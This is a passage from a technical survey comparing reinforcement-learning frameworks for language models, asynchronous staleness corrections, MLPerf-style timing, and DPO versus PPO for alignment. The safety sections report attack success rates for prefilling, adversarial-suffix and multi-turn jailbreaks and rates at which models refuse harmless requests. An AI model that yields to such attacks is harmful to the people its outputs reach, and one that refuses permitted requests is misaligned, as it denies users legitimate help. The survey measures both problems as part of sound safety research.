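| Jiang and colleagues | Own system won; verl beat OpenRLHF | — | Up to 256 A100s, among others | PPO, mainly 8B | Similar reward to verl's over 50 steps |

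Testers who compared their own system with others found theirs fastest in every case except RLinf's, which was a near tie. *SeamlessFlow* (2025) and *History Rhymes* also report speed gains over verl. This pattern would appear even if every measurement were honest, because researchers seldom write a paper about a new system that is slower than the old one. Readers also can't rank the new systems by the size of their reported gains. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists such gains for four frameworks in a separate table, partly because they were measured with different baselines, cluster sizes and processors.

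A test's ranking of the baselines is more trustworthy than its result for the tester's own system, since a tester usually cares less about which rival comes second. verl beat OpenRLHF at PPO-style training in tests by verl's developers, by a group that built on verl, and by a group that includes an OpenRLHF author. Only the test by OpenRLHF's developers put OpenRLHF ahead of verl. TRL came last in tests by OpenRLHF's developers and by prospective users at Meta, though that ranking is less certain because version numbers are missing. All of these rankings may be out of date, since OpenRLHF's project page now advertises a new backend, Molt, as more powerful than the DeepSpeed software used for its 2025 results.

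The comparisons may also disagree about OpenRLHF because they tested different alignment methods. OpenRLHF was slower in the tests that used four models and faster in the one that trained a single model with checkable rewards. If memory management is the reason, PPO's extra models would slow OpenRLHF users more than verl users, giving OpenRLHF users a stronger incentive to switch to a method like GRPO. Running PPO and DAPO on both frameworks, on the same GPUs and with each framework tuned, would show whether this effect is real.

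## Asynchronous training, where higher speed changes the learning

Most of the runs compared so far were synchronous, meaning that the trainer updates the policy on a whole batch of rollouts before the policy starts generating the next batch. Asynchronous frameworks run generation and training at the same time. Their reported speedups are often larger, but many of them get these speedups partly by training the policy on text that an older version of it generated. These frameworks don't do the same work as synchronous ones, so throughput alone isn't enough to judge which is better.

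### Why processors sit idle

In a synchronous run, the update has to wait for the longest response in the batch, and response lengths vary enormously in reasoning tasks. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DORA*, a paper from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, logged a mathematics run in which the average response at step 100 had 3,536 tokens and the longest had 30,720. If every response keeps its place in the batch until the longest one ends, the unused share of the batch is

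1 − 3,536 ÷ 30,720 ≈ 88.5%.

This overstates the possible gain, because continuous batching fills some of the empty slots with waiting prompts, and because generation is only part of a step.

The mildest form of asynchronous training leaves the learning unchanged. In *Periodic Asynchrony*, Lu and Luo (2025) describe a system they built at a Chinese bank. The trainer starts computing on each rollout as soon as it is complete but updates the policy only after the whole batch. Every rollout therefore comes from the same version of the policy, and the order of the rollouts doesn't matter because the update sums their contributions. If generation takes 70 seconds and training takes 30, overlapping them shortens a step from 100 seconds to about 70. The speedup can approach twofold only when the two stages take equally long.

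That calculation assumes a baseline in which generation and training have separate processors and each group waits for the other. verl usually lets both stages take turns on all the processors, so it already wastes less processor time. With an 8-billion-parameter model, Lu and Luo's system was 1.92 times as fast as its own synchronous version but only 1.24 times as fast as verl.

Fully asynchronous systems don't wait for a whole batch of responses to finish. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used three-quarters of its GPUs for generation and the rest for training. The generators run continuously, and the trainer updates the policy whenever it has enough rollouts. When new parameters arrive, the generators pause, load them, recompute their cache for the text so far, and continue the same responses. A long response can therefore begin under one version of the policy and end under another.

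### Staleness and its correction

If version 10 of the policy generates a rollout and the trainer uses it to update version 14, the rollout has a staleness of 4. AReaL limits staleness by not starting new rollouts when generation is too far ahead of training. Suppose each update uses 512 rollouts and the policy is at version 10. The generators may have started at most 11 × 512 = 5,632 rollouts since the run began if the limit is 0, or 15 × 512 = 7,680 if it is 4.

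Stale rollouts contain too much of what the old policy liked to write and too little of what the new one would write. The standard correction is an importance weight, the token's probability under the newer policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Say the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the policy now awaiting its update gives it 0.30. In 100 attempts the old policy would have written the token about 20 times and the newer one about 30. Multiplying each occurrence by

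0.30 ÷ 0.20 = 1.5

makes the 20 count as 30.

Ordinary PPO also uses this ratio to limit how far an update may move the policy. If the limit is 20% and the token in the example has a positive advantage, its ratio of 1.5 is already past the limit, so the token contributes nothing to the update, even though the update hasn't moved the policy yet. Fu and colleagues use 1.5 only as the weight and measure the movement from 0.30, the token's probability just before the update. The update can then raise the probability to 0.36 before the limit applies. If the token's advantage is 0.5, its initial contribution to the objective is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

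The correction works less well as the old and new policies diverge. A token whose probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.05 gets a weight of 50 and can outweigh the rest of the batch. Tokens that the old policy almost never generated may be missing from the data, and weighting can't replace them.

Fu and colleagues tested the correction by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with different staleness limits. The table gives scores on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems.

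| Staleness limit | Ordinary PPO | Corrected PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 42.0 | – |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| None | 34.0 | 36.9 |

With the correction, the score stayed within a point of the synchronous run up to a staleness limit of 8. With no limit, it fell by five points even with the correction. Each result comes from a single random seed, and the details look unreliable. For example, ordinary PPO did much worse at a limit of 4 than with no limit, which contradicts the paper's statement that more staleness consistently hurts. But at every limit of 4 or more, the corrected run scored higher than ordinary PPO on all four of the paper's mathematics tests, so the benefit is unlikely to be due to one bad run.

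### When two programs disagree about the same policy

Even without staleness, the policy that generates text can differ from the one being trained. Most frameworks generate with one program, such as vLLM or SGLang, and train with another. Both load the same parameters, but they may round numbers differently or add them in a different order, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The gap widens when the two programs use different number formats. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes 8-bit generation with 16-bit training as a common setup.

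Suppose the generation software samples a token with probability 0.30, but the training software computes 0.27 for the same token and policy version. The correct importance weight is 0.27 ÷ 0.30 = 0.9. Some frameworks instead have the training software recompute the old probability before the update, which gives 0.27 ÷ 0.27 = 1 and leaves the mismatch in the data uncorrected. If a framework keeps the generator's 0.30 in the denominator, one weight corrects for both staleness and the mismatch. Some frameworks now include corrections of this kind.

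Small disagreements matter more for rare tokens, because a change from 0.001 to 0.002 doubles the ratio. They can also build up over a long response. If the training software gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability just 0.1% lower, the whole response becomes

0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37

times as probable. In practice the errors partly cancel, and methods that weight each token separately never use this product directly. But an algorithm that compares whole responses has to deal with it somehow.

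The mismatch could plausibly destabilise a run, because it pushes the policy in directions that the objective doesn't account for. SemiAnalysis's experiments don't show whether it did. Three of the four runs used 8-bit generation and 16-bit training. The fourth used 16-bit numbers for both, but also a different framework, different hardware and longer responses. One of the 8-bit runs solved few of its programming problems, but Chen and colleagues suspect another cause. The framework had paused unfinished rollouts and resumed them after an update, so the new policy had to continue from files that an older one had half edited. Separating these explanations would require repeating the same run with only the number format changed.

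### Tokens generated and tokens used

A simple synchronous framework trains on nearly everything it generates, so a single throughput figure describes both generation and training. An asynchronous framework may leave rollouts in a queue, discard them as too stale or abandon them halfway. Its advertised generation rate could therefore be high even if the trainer receives only part of the output.

AReaL's *Benchmark Results* (2025), a guide to reproducing its comparison with verl, therefore calculates throughput by counting only the tokens used in each training step and dividing by the time that step took. The guide also warns against forcing every response to the maximum length, which Sheng and colleagues did in the HybridFlow test.

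Chen and colleagues measured how large the gap between generated and used rollouts can be. In one run, they trained a Qwen model of 235 billion parameters to fix software bugs. The framework, Prime RL, started more rollouts than it needed and dropped the unfinished or failed ones once it had enough. It discarded 60% of them. At that rate, filling a batch of 512 requires starting about

512 ÷ 0.4 = 1,280 rollouts.

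Many of the discarded rollouts had not finished, so the share of tokens wasted was not necessarily 60%. The trainer spent 30% of the time waiting, even though generation had three times as many GPUs.

In another run, with a model called GLM-5, the trainer spent 74% of the time waiting, mainly because the tasks were too easy. On average, the model succeeded on every attempt at 55% of the problems. GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of rollouts with identical rewards, so the framework filtered those groups out. Harder problems might have helped more than a faster generator.

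Prime RL's developers supplied recipes and hardware for the experiments, and the verl and slime developers also helped. Their help makes serious setup mistakes less likely, but the runs still can't be used to rank the frameworks, because the models and tasks differed too.

Discarding unfinished rollouts can also bias what the policy learns, since it removes long responses more often than short ones. In the DORA logs, responses to problems that the policy solved one to three times in 16 were about 1.4 times as long as responses to problems it solved nearly every time. A framework that drops slow rollouts will therefore tend to train on easier problems. It might also favour brief refusals over careful explanations in alignment training, though these tests did not measure that.

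Throughput can mislead even when it counts only the tokens that reach the trainer. Lu and Luo's system can process a prompt once and share the result among several responses, so it has fewer tokens to process. In their GPU test, it trained on 62.4 million tokens, against 85.9 million for verl, and its throughput was 3.09 times as high. Dividing each system's tokens by its throughput implies that verl took about 4.3 times as long. The throughput ratio understates the gain here because verl's token count includes repeated processing of the same prompts.

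### Speedups after a check on quality

AReaL's headline speedup of 2.77x is relative to its own synchronous version. Its gain over verl was smaller, because verl was faster than that synchronous version at every size.

| Model | verl | AReaL, synchronous | AReaL | Speedup over verl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 33.6 h | 41.0 h | 14.8 h | 2.27x |
| 7B | 52.1 h | 57.7 h | 25.4 h | 2.05x |
| 14B | 44.4 h | 48.8 h | 21.9 h | 2.03x |
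| 32B | 46.4 h | 51.1 h | 31.1 h | 1.49x |

Fu and colleagues estimated verl's hours from its measured throughput instead of running it to the end. But at each size all the systems had the same number of updates, and the asynchronous models scored about as well as those from AReaL's synchronous version. The asynchronous 7B model scored 63.1 on AIME24, compared with 63.0 for the synchronous one, and the 32B models scored 61.0 and 61.2 respectively on a programming test. This is good evidence that the faster training didn't reduce quality much on mathematics and code, although each score again comes from one run.

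Lu and Luo got a much less favourable result for AReaL when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with eight A100 GPUs.

| System | Tokens trained per second per GPU | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| verl 0.7.0 | 489 | 78.2% |
| AReaL 0.5.0 | 1,068 | 68.1% |
| Lu and Luo's system | 1,510 | 77.6% |

AReaL was more than twice as fast as verl but ten points less accurate. The test has 1,319 problems, so the gap is about 133 answers, far more than chance in the choice of problems would explain. Lu and Luo say that training on older data may have caused it. This is doubtful because they set AReaL's staleness limit to 1, and Fu and colleagues saw no loss at that setting. A configuration mistake or an unlucky run could also be responsible. Rerunning AReaL with the limit at 0 would help distinguish these explanations. Until someone does, the result doesn't prove that AReaL harms accuracy,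 but it is a reason to check the trained model's accuracy after switching frameworks.

A comparison in *Laminar* (Sheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025) separates speed from learning more directly. The paper, whose first author also led HybridFlow, describes an asynchronous system built on verl. Each generator finishes a response with the policy version that started it, then fetches the latest parameters from ordinary computer memory without waiting for the other generators. When some generators have only a few long responses left, Laminar moves those responses onto fewer machines and frees the others.

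Laminar's throughput was up to 5.48 times that of competing systems on clusters of up to 1,024 GPUs. But it reached the same reward only 1.77 times as fast as synchronous verl with a 7B model and 1.59 times as fast with a 32B model. The largest throughput gain may come from a bigger cluster than the reward tests used, so worse learning may not explain the whole difference. A team that estimated its training time from the throughput figure could still expect a much larger speedup than it would get.

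In the same experiments, AReaL had higher throughput than verl, but verl reached the target reward sooner than AReaL and the other asynchronous baselines. One reason is that the testers ran AReaL with no staleness limit when they measured its speed and with a limit of 4 when they measured its learning. Both choices are defensible, since the first shows AReaL at its fastest and the second follows its developers' advice, but no user could get both results from one run. Laminar's staleness never went above 4 in the tests.

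*DORA* also generates each response with a single version of the policy. It holds several versions in memory so that long responses can finish while new ones start on the latest parameters. With a 32B model on 128 GPUs, it processed about 34,000 tokens per second. That was 2.6 times as fast as the open-source framework slime in synchronous mode (13,000) and 1.76 times as fast as slime when it paused long responses and resumed them later (19,300).

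Most of the second gap probably has little to do with the new design. DORA was only 1.11 times as fast as the DORA team's own version of the pause-and-resume approach. That version must have processed about 34,100 ÷ 1.11 ≈ 30,700 tokens per second, or 1.6 times slime's rate for a similar technique, and the rest of the team's software, or its tuning, accounts for that difference. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (Chikhi, Zuin and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects more openly. The complete system was up to 3.22 times as fast as MindSpeed-RL, but the scheduling method in the title reduced the average step time by 10.9%, a speedup of about 1.12 times.

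*DORA* includes one useful test of training quality and one weak one. Over 100 steps with a staleness limit of 3, its average reward closely followed that of synchronous training, while two other asynchronous designs ended lower. The weak test compares how often fresh and stale rollouts were correct. Fresh ones succeeded 58.9% of the time and those one version old 55.6%, but the gap nearly vanished after the team sorted problems by difficulty. However, the team measured difficulty by the success rate of the same rollouts, so fresh and stale rollouts on problems rated equally difficult were bound to have similar success rates. Sorting by the starting model's success rate would have avoided this, but the test still would not show whether the policy learns as well from stale rollouts.

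These results support a staleness limit of about 3 to 8 updates for mathematics and code, as long as the method suits stale data. The support is weaker for alignment to human preferences. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work in which staleness harmed RLHF, and all the quality tests above used answers that a program can check. None measured harmful outputs or resistance to attack.

If asynchronous training does keep its quality there, it could favour methods that generate text during training. It would speed up PPO and GRPO but not DPO, which has no generation stage to overlap with training.

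### How MLPerf times a run to a fixed quality

MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* benchmark suite avoids much of this trouble by measuring how long it takes to train a given model on given data to a target quality. An older image-recognition test required 75.9% accuracy. Most of the current language tests use validation loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it hasn't trained on.

The suite requires several runs because chance affects how long training takes. MLCommons drops the fastest and slowest runs and averages the others. Its test with GPT-OSS 20B, a language model that uses 3.6 billion of its 21 billion parameters for each token, requires ten runs, each trained until it reaches a loss of 3.34. MLCommons gives the example of one run that needs 170,000 training samples and another that needs 250,000 purely by chance. The first would appear almost 1.5 times as fast, a larger speedup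 than several that framework papers report.

Early versions of this test varied by about 15% from run to run. The designers found that they had been shuffling the validation data before each check, so each check used different samples. They switched to the same 1,024 samples every time, changed an optimizer setting that sometimes destabilised runs, and standardised the starting weights. Variation fell below 5%. With 15% variation, even an average of ten runs would have a standard error of nearly 5% (15 ÷ √10), compared with about 1.6% at 5% variation.

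MLCommons limits tuning so that submitters win through better systems rather than better settings. In the GPT-OSS test, they may change only the batch size, the learning rate and the length of the learning-rate warm-up. In a smaller Llama test, they may change the same three settings, and their runs must also match reference data on how quickly the model should learn. If a run reaches the target in unusually few passes through the data, MLCommons can adjust its time to reflect the expected number of passes. For DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, MLCommons sets a minimum batch size of 15,360 to prevent what it calls "hero runs" with tiny batches that nobody would use in production. Teams that want to change the model can enter a separate open division.

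These rules still leave some room for specialised tuning. NVIDIA reported reaching the DeepSeek-V3 target in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GPUs, which is not a typical training job. But the result does show that the faster system learned as much as the rules required.

MLCommons (2026) released the results of version 6.0 on June 16, 2026. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* notes that the round had seven tests. Five trained or fine-tuned language models, one trained an image generator and one trained a recommendation system. None used reinforcement learning. Earlier versions included a reinforcement learning test, last used in version 2.1, in which a program learned the board game Go until it won half its games against a fixed opponent. Timing reinforcement learning to a fixed quality is therefore possible in principle. It is harder for language models because a good response, unlike a win at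 Go, has no single definition.

### A quality target for alignment training

A test of alignment frameworks would have to fix the starting model, the prompts, and the source of the rewards. Otherwise a team could finish sooner by choosing a reward model that gives high scores more easily. Submitters could choose their own staleness limits and number formats, as long as they disclosed them, because a choice that harmed learning would make them finish later. The measured time would have to include generation, scoring, and updates, and submitters would have to list every GPU they used for these steps.

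The target would need at least three parts: a minimum score for helpfulness or ability, a maximum rate of harmful outputs, and a minimum share of harmless requests answered. The same saved version of the model should meet all three, because a model might be safe at one point in training and capable at another without ever being both at once.

An example shows what a capability score alone would miss. Suppose two frameworks train the same model with the same method, and both keep meeting each requirement once they first reach it.

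| | Framework A | Framework B |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the mathematics target | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Falls below the limit on harmful outputs | 7 hours | 9 hours |
| Meets both requirements | 7 hours | 9 hours |

B reaches the required mathematics score 1.5 times as fast as A, but A meets both the mathematics and safety requirements two hours before B. B might have trained mostly on short, easy rollouts, or its staleness might have slowed learning from the safety rewards more than from the mathematics rewards. The mathematics score wouldn't reveal the delay in meeting the safety requirement, because it doesn't measure how a model answers a request for help with a crime.

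The harm test should use new prompts, including adversarial ones, and a different judge from the reward model used in training. It also needs enough prompts to show that harmful responses are rare. If a model gives no harmful responses to 300 independently chosen prompts, a tester can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. A few dozen prompts would be too few to show this. Checking the model every few minutes also gives a borderline model many chances to pass by luck. A final check on prompts not used in earlier checks would reduce this risk.

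The obvious objection is cost, which Fu and colleagues gave as their reason for not repeating their large runs. The smallest of those runs used 128 GPUs for 14.8 hours. But a benchmark can be smaller. MLCommons chose the GPT-OSS test partly so that organisations with a single eight-GPU server could take part, and its designers say one run takes about 6.5 hours. An alignment test could also be kept small by using a small model and short responses, although it would provide less evidence about the long responses for which asynchronous systems gain the most.

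## Llama 3 and the choice of DPO over PPO

A developer can also reduce training costs by switching to an alignment method that needs less compute. Meta did this for Llama 3, a family of language models released in 2024, the largest with 405 billion parameters. Llama 2 had gone through several rounds of PPO, according to *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026). For Llama 3, Meta used DPO instead, and its technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives DPO's lower compute requirement as one of the reasons.

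### How DPO avoids rollouts and a reward model

PPO and DPO have the same goal, a high reward with little drift from the reference model. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, set out how DPO pursues it without a separate reward model. If r is the reward for a response y and β is the strength of the KL penalty, the best possible policy gives that response the probability

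π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r ÷ β) ÷ Z,

where π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model and Z makes the probabilities of all responses add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r = β × log(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)) + β × log Z.

Nobody can calculate Z in practice, because it covers every response the model could write. But DPO needs only the difference between two rewards. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that this difference alone determines how likely a person is to prefer one response to another. Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels, and the loss for one pair is

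loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y_w) ÷ π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l) ÷ π_ref(y_l))]).

y_w is the response the annotator preferred, and y_l is the one they rejected. Each inner logarithm measures how much more probable the response is under the policy than under the reference model. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z) turns the result into the policy's implied probability that a person prefers y_w. With a larger β, the policy can reach the same loss while moving less from the reference model.

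The dataset already contains both responses, so the policy only calculates their probabilities and doesn't generate text. The log ratios replace a reward model's scores.

Suppose β is 0.1, Meta's setting for Llama 3, and the reference model gives the two responses log-probabilities of −40 and −42. The table shows two policies that training might produce.

| | Preferred | Rejected | Change in preferred minus change in rejected | Loss |
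|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −40 | −42 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Policy A | −37 | −49 | 3 − (−7) = 10 | 0.313 |
| Policy B | −45 | −57 | −5 − (−15) = 10 | 0.313 |

Both policies have the same loss, −log σ(0.1 × 10) ≈ 0.313. But policy B has made the preferred response about 150 times less probable than it was at the start (e^5 ≈ 148). Its loss still matches policy A's because the rejected response's probability fell by an even larger factor. The probability removed from both responses goes to others, and the loss does not control which ones. Meta's researchers added a second term, with a weight of 0.2, that directly favours a high probability for the preferred response.

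### What can be inferred from Meta's reasons

Meta's researchers also tried PPO. They write that with large models DPO needed less compute than PPO and also gave better results, most clearly on tests of how well a model follows instructions, such as IFEval. They also describe reinforcement learning algorithms in general as less stable and harder to scale. But they give no computing times or scores for their PPO runs.

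"The Llama 3 Herd of Models" shows that Meta considered compute when it chose DPO over PPO, but not that compute decided the choice. Meta found that DPO both needed less compute and performed better, so either reason alone would have favored it. Separating the two reasons would require knowing what Meta would have done if PPO had scored slightly higher.

The two reasons may also be connected, since PPO's quality depends heavily on tuning. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% of introductory programming problems before PPO and only 18.0% after a basic version of it. Rescaled advantages, larger batches and a gradually updated reference model raised the figure to 44.4%. Finding such settings takes a lot of compute for a very large model. *LlamaRL* (2025), a paper from Meta, puts the minimum for running PPO on the 405-billion-parameter model at 512 H100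 GPUs. If Meta tuned PPO less thoroughly because each run needed so much compute, PPO could have performed worse in its tests as a result. Meta has not published enough about those runs to check this.

DPO also saved less than a direct comparison with PPO suggests. Meta still trained a reward model and used it for rejection sampling, in which the policy generates 10 to 30 responses to a prompt and the reward model selects the best one for supervised fine-tuning. DPO removed text generation from one stage of the pipeline, but the rest still needed it.

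### Fresh preference data in each round

Standard DPO trains on a fixed dataset, often of another model's responses. Meta instead trained Llama 3 in six rounds. In each round, annotators compared responses from Meta's latest models, and DPO trained mainly on the newest comparisons. This kept the data closer to what the policy would write.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. They started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and varied how often they copied the latest parameters to the model generating the responses. A reward model ranked the responses to chat prompts, and a program checked the answers to mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy on a mathematics test and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following test judged by GPT-4.

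| Training | Generator updated | Mathematics | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | Every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | Every step | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Refreshing the responses helped much more than replacing DPO with GRPO. Updating every ten steps was nearly as good as updating every step, and it lets a team generate many responses in parallel without waiting for the trainer. The chat results are somewhat uncertain because the policies learned to exploit the reward model's preference for long answers. AlpacaEval's length-controlled score and the researchers' choice of checkpoints should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

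With only six rounds, Llama 3 refreshed far less often than once every ten steps, so its training falls somewhere between offline and semi-online DPO. This matters for judging safety because offline DPO has produced the worst results.

### Harmful outputs after DPO and PPO

In 2024, Xu and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on safety, using the preference data published with Safe RLHF. If both responses in a pair were safe, the more helpful one was marked as preferred; otherwise, the safer one was. They started with Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They scored the results with the reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF, which they had not used in training. Helpfulness was measured relative to the Safe RLHF project's released model.

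| Training | Harmful outputs | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.4% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 44.6% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on safe responses | 28.2% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 19.2% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 4.2% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 0.1% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 0.5% | 1.69 |

With the same starting model and preference data, plain DPO produced harmful outputs 44.6% of the time, compared with 0.5% for PPO. Xu and colleagues reduced DPO's rate to 0.1% by changing its data. In this iterative version, the policy wrote new responses in each round and a reward model labelled them. When both methods started from the original Llama, iterative DPO produced no harmful outputs, while PPO's rate was 1.4%. PPO's clearer advantage over iterative DPO was in helpfulness.

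These results are evidence against using plain DPO on someone else's data, but they do not show that PPO is safer than every form of DPO. They also come from small 2023 models, and the harm figures rely on a single automated judge. Two of the researchers, Fu and Gao, later led work on AReaL, so the group had expertise in online training. It had also put considerable effort into improving PPO.

Llama 3's training was closer to the iterative version, so the 44.6% figure is a poor guide to DPO's effect on it. Meta's researchers report a much better balance between helpfulness and harmlessness than in Llama 2, which had used PPO. But Meta had also changed the data and trained a much larger model, so this does not show that DPO is safer either. Isolating the method's effect would require a PPO version of Llama 3, tested in the same way.

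### Why DPO can fail to teach refusals

Policy B in the earlier example shows one weakness of the DPO loss. Xu and colleagues give an extreme case with three possible responses, where the dataset compares only the first two. DPO can minimise its loss by giving the rejected response zero probability and putting 90% on the third response, which no annotator saw. PPO avoids this in their example because the reference model gives the third response zero probability, so the KL penalty for producing it would be infinite. Real models give almost every response some small probability, so this protection is weaker in practice.

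Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, identify another weakness. The strength of each DPO update is proportional to 1 − σ, which is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.27 for policies A and B. If the difference in the table grew from 10 to 50, 1 − σ would fall to 0.007. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, training then almost stops, even if the model is still unlikely to refuse a harmful request.

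Their alternative, DOOR, trains the model directly to refuse and separately makes harmful responses less probable. It also trains the model to refuse after the first few words of a harmful answer, which prepares it for prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes those words. A further version, W-DOOR, gives extra weight to the tokens that matter most for a refusal. The table shows how often attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded and how often the model refused harmless requests.

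| Training | Prefilling | Adversarial suffix (GCG) | Multi-turn | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% | 44.0% |

DPO made the model more resistant to prefilling, but supervised fine-tuning on refusals, including refusals after the start of a harmful answer, worked better. None of the methods helped much against multi-turn attacks, which lead up to a harmful request over several messages. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, these attacks succeeded less often against DPO (44.6%) than against DOOR (52.5%).

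A simpler fix changes only the data. In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) cut the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one, a technique they call POET. DPO weights every token equally, so a long continuation can outweigh the opening words, where a model usually either refuses or complies. They trained models on safety preferences and tested them on 500 harmful instructions. POET raised the share of safe responses from 45.2% to 82.1% for Mistral 7B and from 78.3% to 87.3% for Llama 3 8B.

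The safety test contained only harmful instructions, so it could not detect whether a model had become safer by refusing too much. POET can also train a model to prefer the worse response when the decisive part of a response comes at the end. It lowered the score by 2.8 points in one of the instruction-following experiments, where cutting the responses changed their quality ranking more often.

DOOR and POET both improve safety without adding rollouts, and POET also shortens some of the text. Neither study tested PPO, so they don't show how the two methods compare with it. They show that some of DPO's safety problems come from how it uses its data and can be fixed without much compute.

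### Rankings that change with model size

Results from small models may not apply to a model with 405 billion parameters. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes in a single framework and tested them on GSM8K. At 1.5 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning scored 54.4%, DPO 49.1% and SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model, 38.7%. At 7 billion, the order reversed, with SimPO at 85.8%, DPO at 83.9% and supervised fine-tuning at 76.4%.

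A form of GRPO beat all three at 1.5 billion parameters, with 58.0%, but Li did not run it on the two larger sizes, so the reversal does not show whether online training keeps its lead as models grow. Some of the reversal reflects how well each model followed the required answer format. On MATH, a harder test, the methods differed by only about half a point at 1.5 billion parameters.

In a separate experiment at that size, Li trained 20 versions of DPO five times each and found none significantly better than the original. Li measured only mathematics, so this does not contradict the safety gains from DOOR and POET. But it is a reason to doubt that a new loss function will help everywhere, and to want safety comparisons at more than one model size.

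### Meta's return to online training

Meta moved back towards reinforcement learning within a year. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes a new process of light supervised fine-tuning, followed by online reinforcement learning and then light DPO. Meta had found that supervised fine-tuning and DPO "can over-constrain the model", limiting its exploration during reinforcement learning and reducing accuracy, particularly in reasoning, coding and mathematics. DPO remained as a final step to fix occasional problems with response quality.

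Xu and colleagues had already found a large difference between PPO and DPO on difficult programming problems. PPO raised a 34-billion-parameter model's pass rate from 15.2% to 22.4%, while DPO reduced it to zero and iterative DPO to 3.2%. A program can check solutions to these problems, so online training can reliably reward solutions that no annotator has seen.

Online training had also become more efficient at Meta. For Llama 4, the company reported a new asynchronous framework that was about ten times as efficient as its previous generation. *LlamaRL* reports a speedup of up to 10.7 times at 405 billion parameters, but this is relative to systems like DeepSpeed-Chat, which is a weak baseline. The paper's own comparison of frameworks lists DeepSpeed-Chat's scale as 65 billion parameters, and HybridFlow had already outperformed DeepSpeed-Chat by a wide margin. Meta's efficiency gain was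 probably real, but these figures do not show how much more efficient its framework was than the best alternative.

Reinforcement learning also seems to have become more stable. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta's announcement of a later model, calls large-scale reinforcement learning "notoriously prone to instability" but reports smooth, predictable gains from it. The announcement does not mention DPO, and it credits the model's strong refusals on dangerous topics to filtered pretraining data, safety-focused post-training and system-level safeguards, so it does not show what reinforcement learning contributed to safety.

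Other developers also train models on their own responses. In their June 2026 survey, Lambert and Timbers list reinforcement learning stages in DeepSeek's models, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1. They credit DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, with making large-scale reinforcement learning the centre of the process. DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra instead combine specialist models through on-policy distillation, in which a general model writes responses and learns to match a specialist's token probabilities. Lambert and Timbers attribute this change to the expense of reinforcement learning and to conflicts between skills trained in the same run.

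DPO is still used, mainly as one of several training stages. The Allen Institute for AI used it between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in Tülu 3 and again in Olmo 3, released in December 2025. Lanchantin and colleagues recommend it when compute is limited, because each update needs only two responses per prompt.

Meta returned to a more compute-intensive type of training when it expected better reasoning and code, which suggests that compute requirements alone do not determine which method is adopted. But Meta was also making that training more efficient and stable at the time, so its choice may still have depended on compute. Faster frameworks can make a compute-intensive method more competitive, as well as encourage teams to replace it. Meta's stated reasons for both changes were compute, stability and performance, and it did not cite a difference in harmful outputs between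 the methods for either change.

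## GRPO and the removal of the value model

Many of the developers who returned to online reinforcement learning chose GRPO over PPO. GRPO drops PPO's value model, which saves memory. Whether it also saves computing time depends on how many rollouts it needs and how much the policy learns from each.

### How a group average replaces the value model

GRPO scores a group of rollouts for each prompt and gives rollout i the advantage

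A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) ÷ std(r),

where r_i is its reward, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the policy writes four solutions to a problem and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct solution gets an advantage of

(1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ 1.73,

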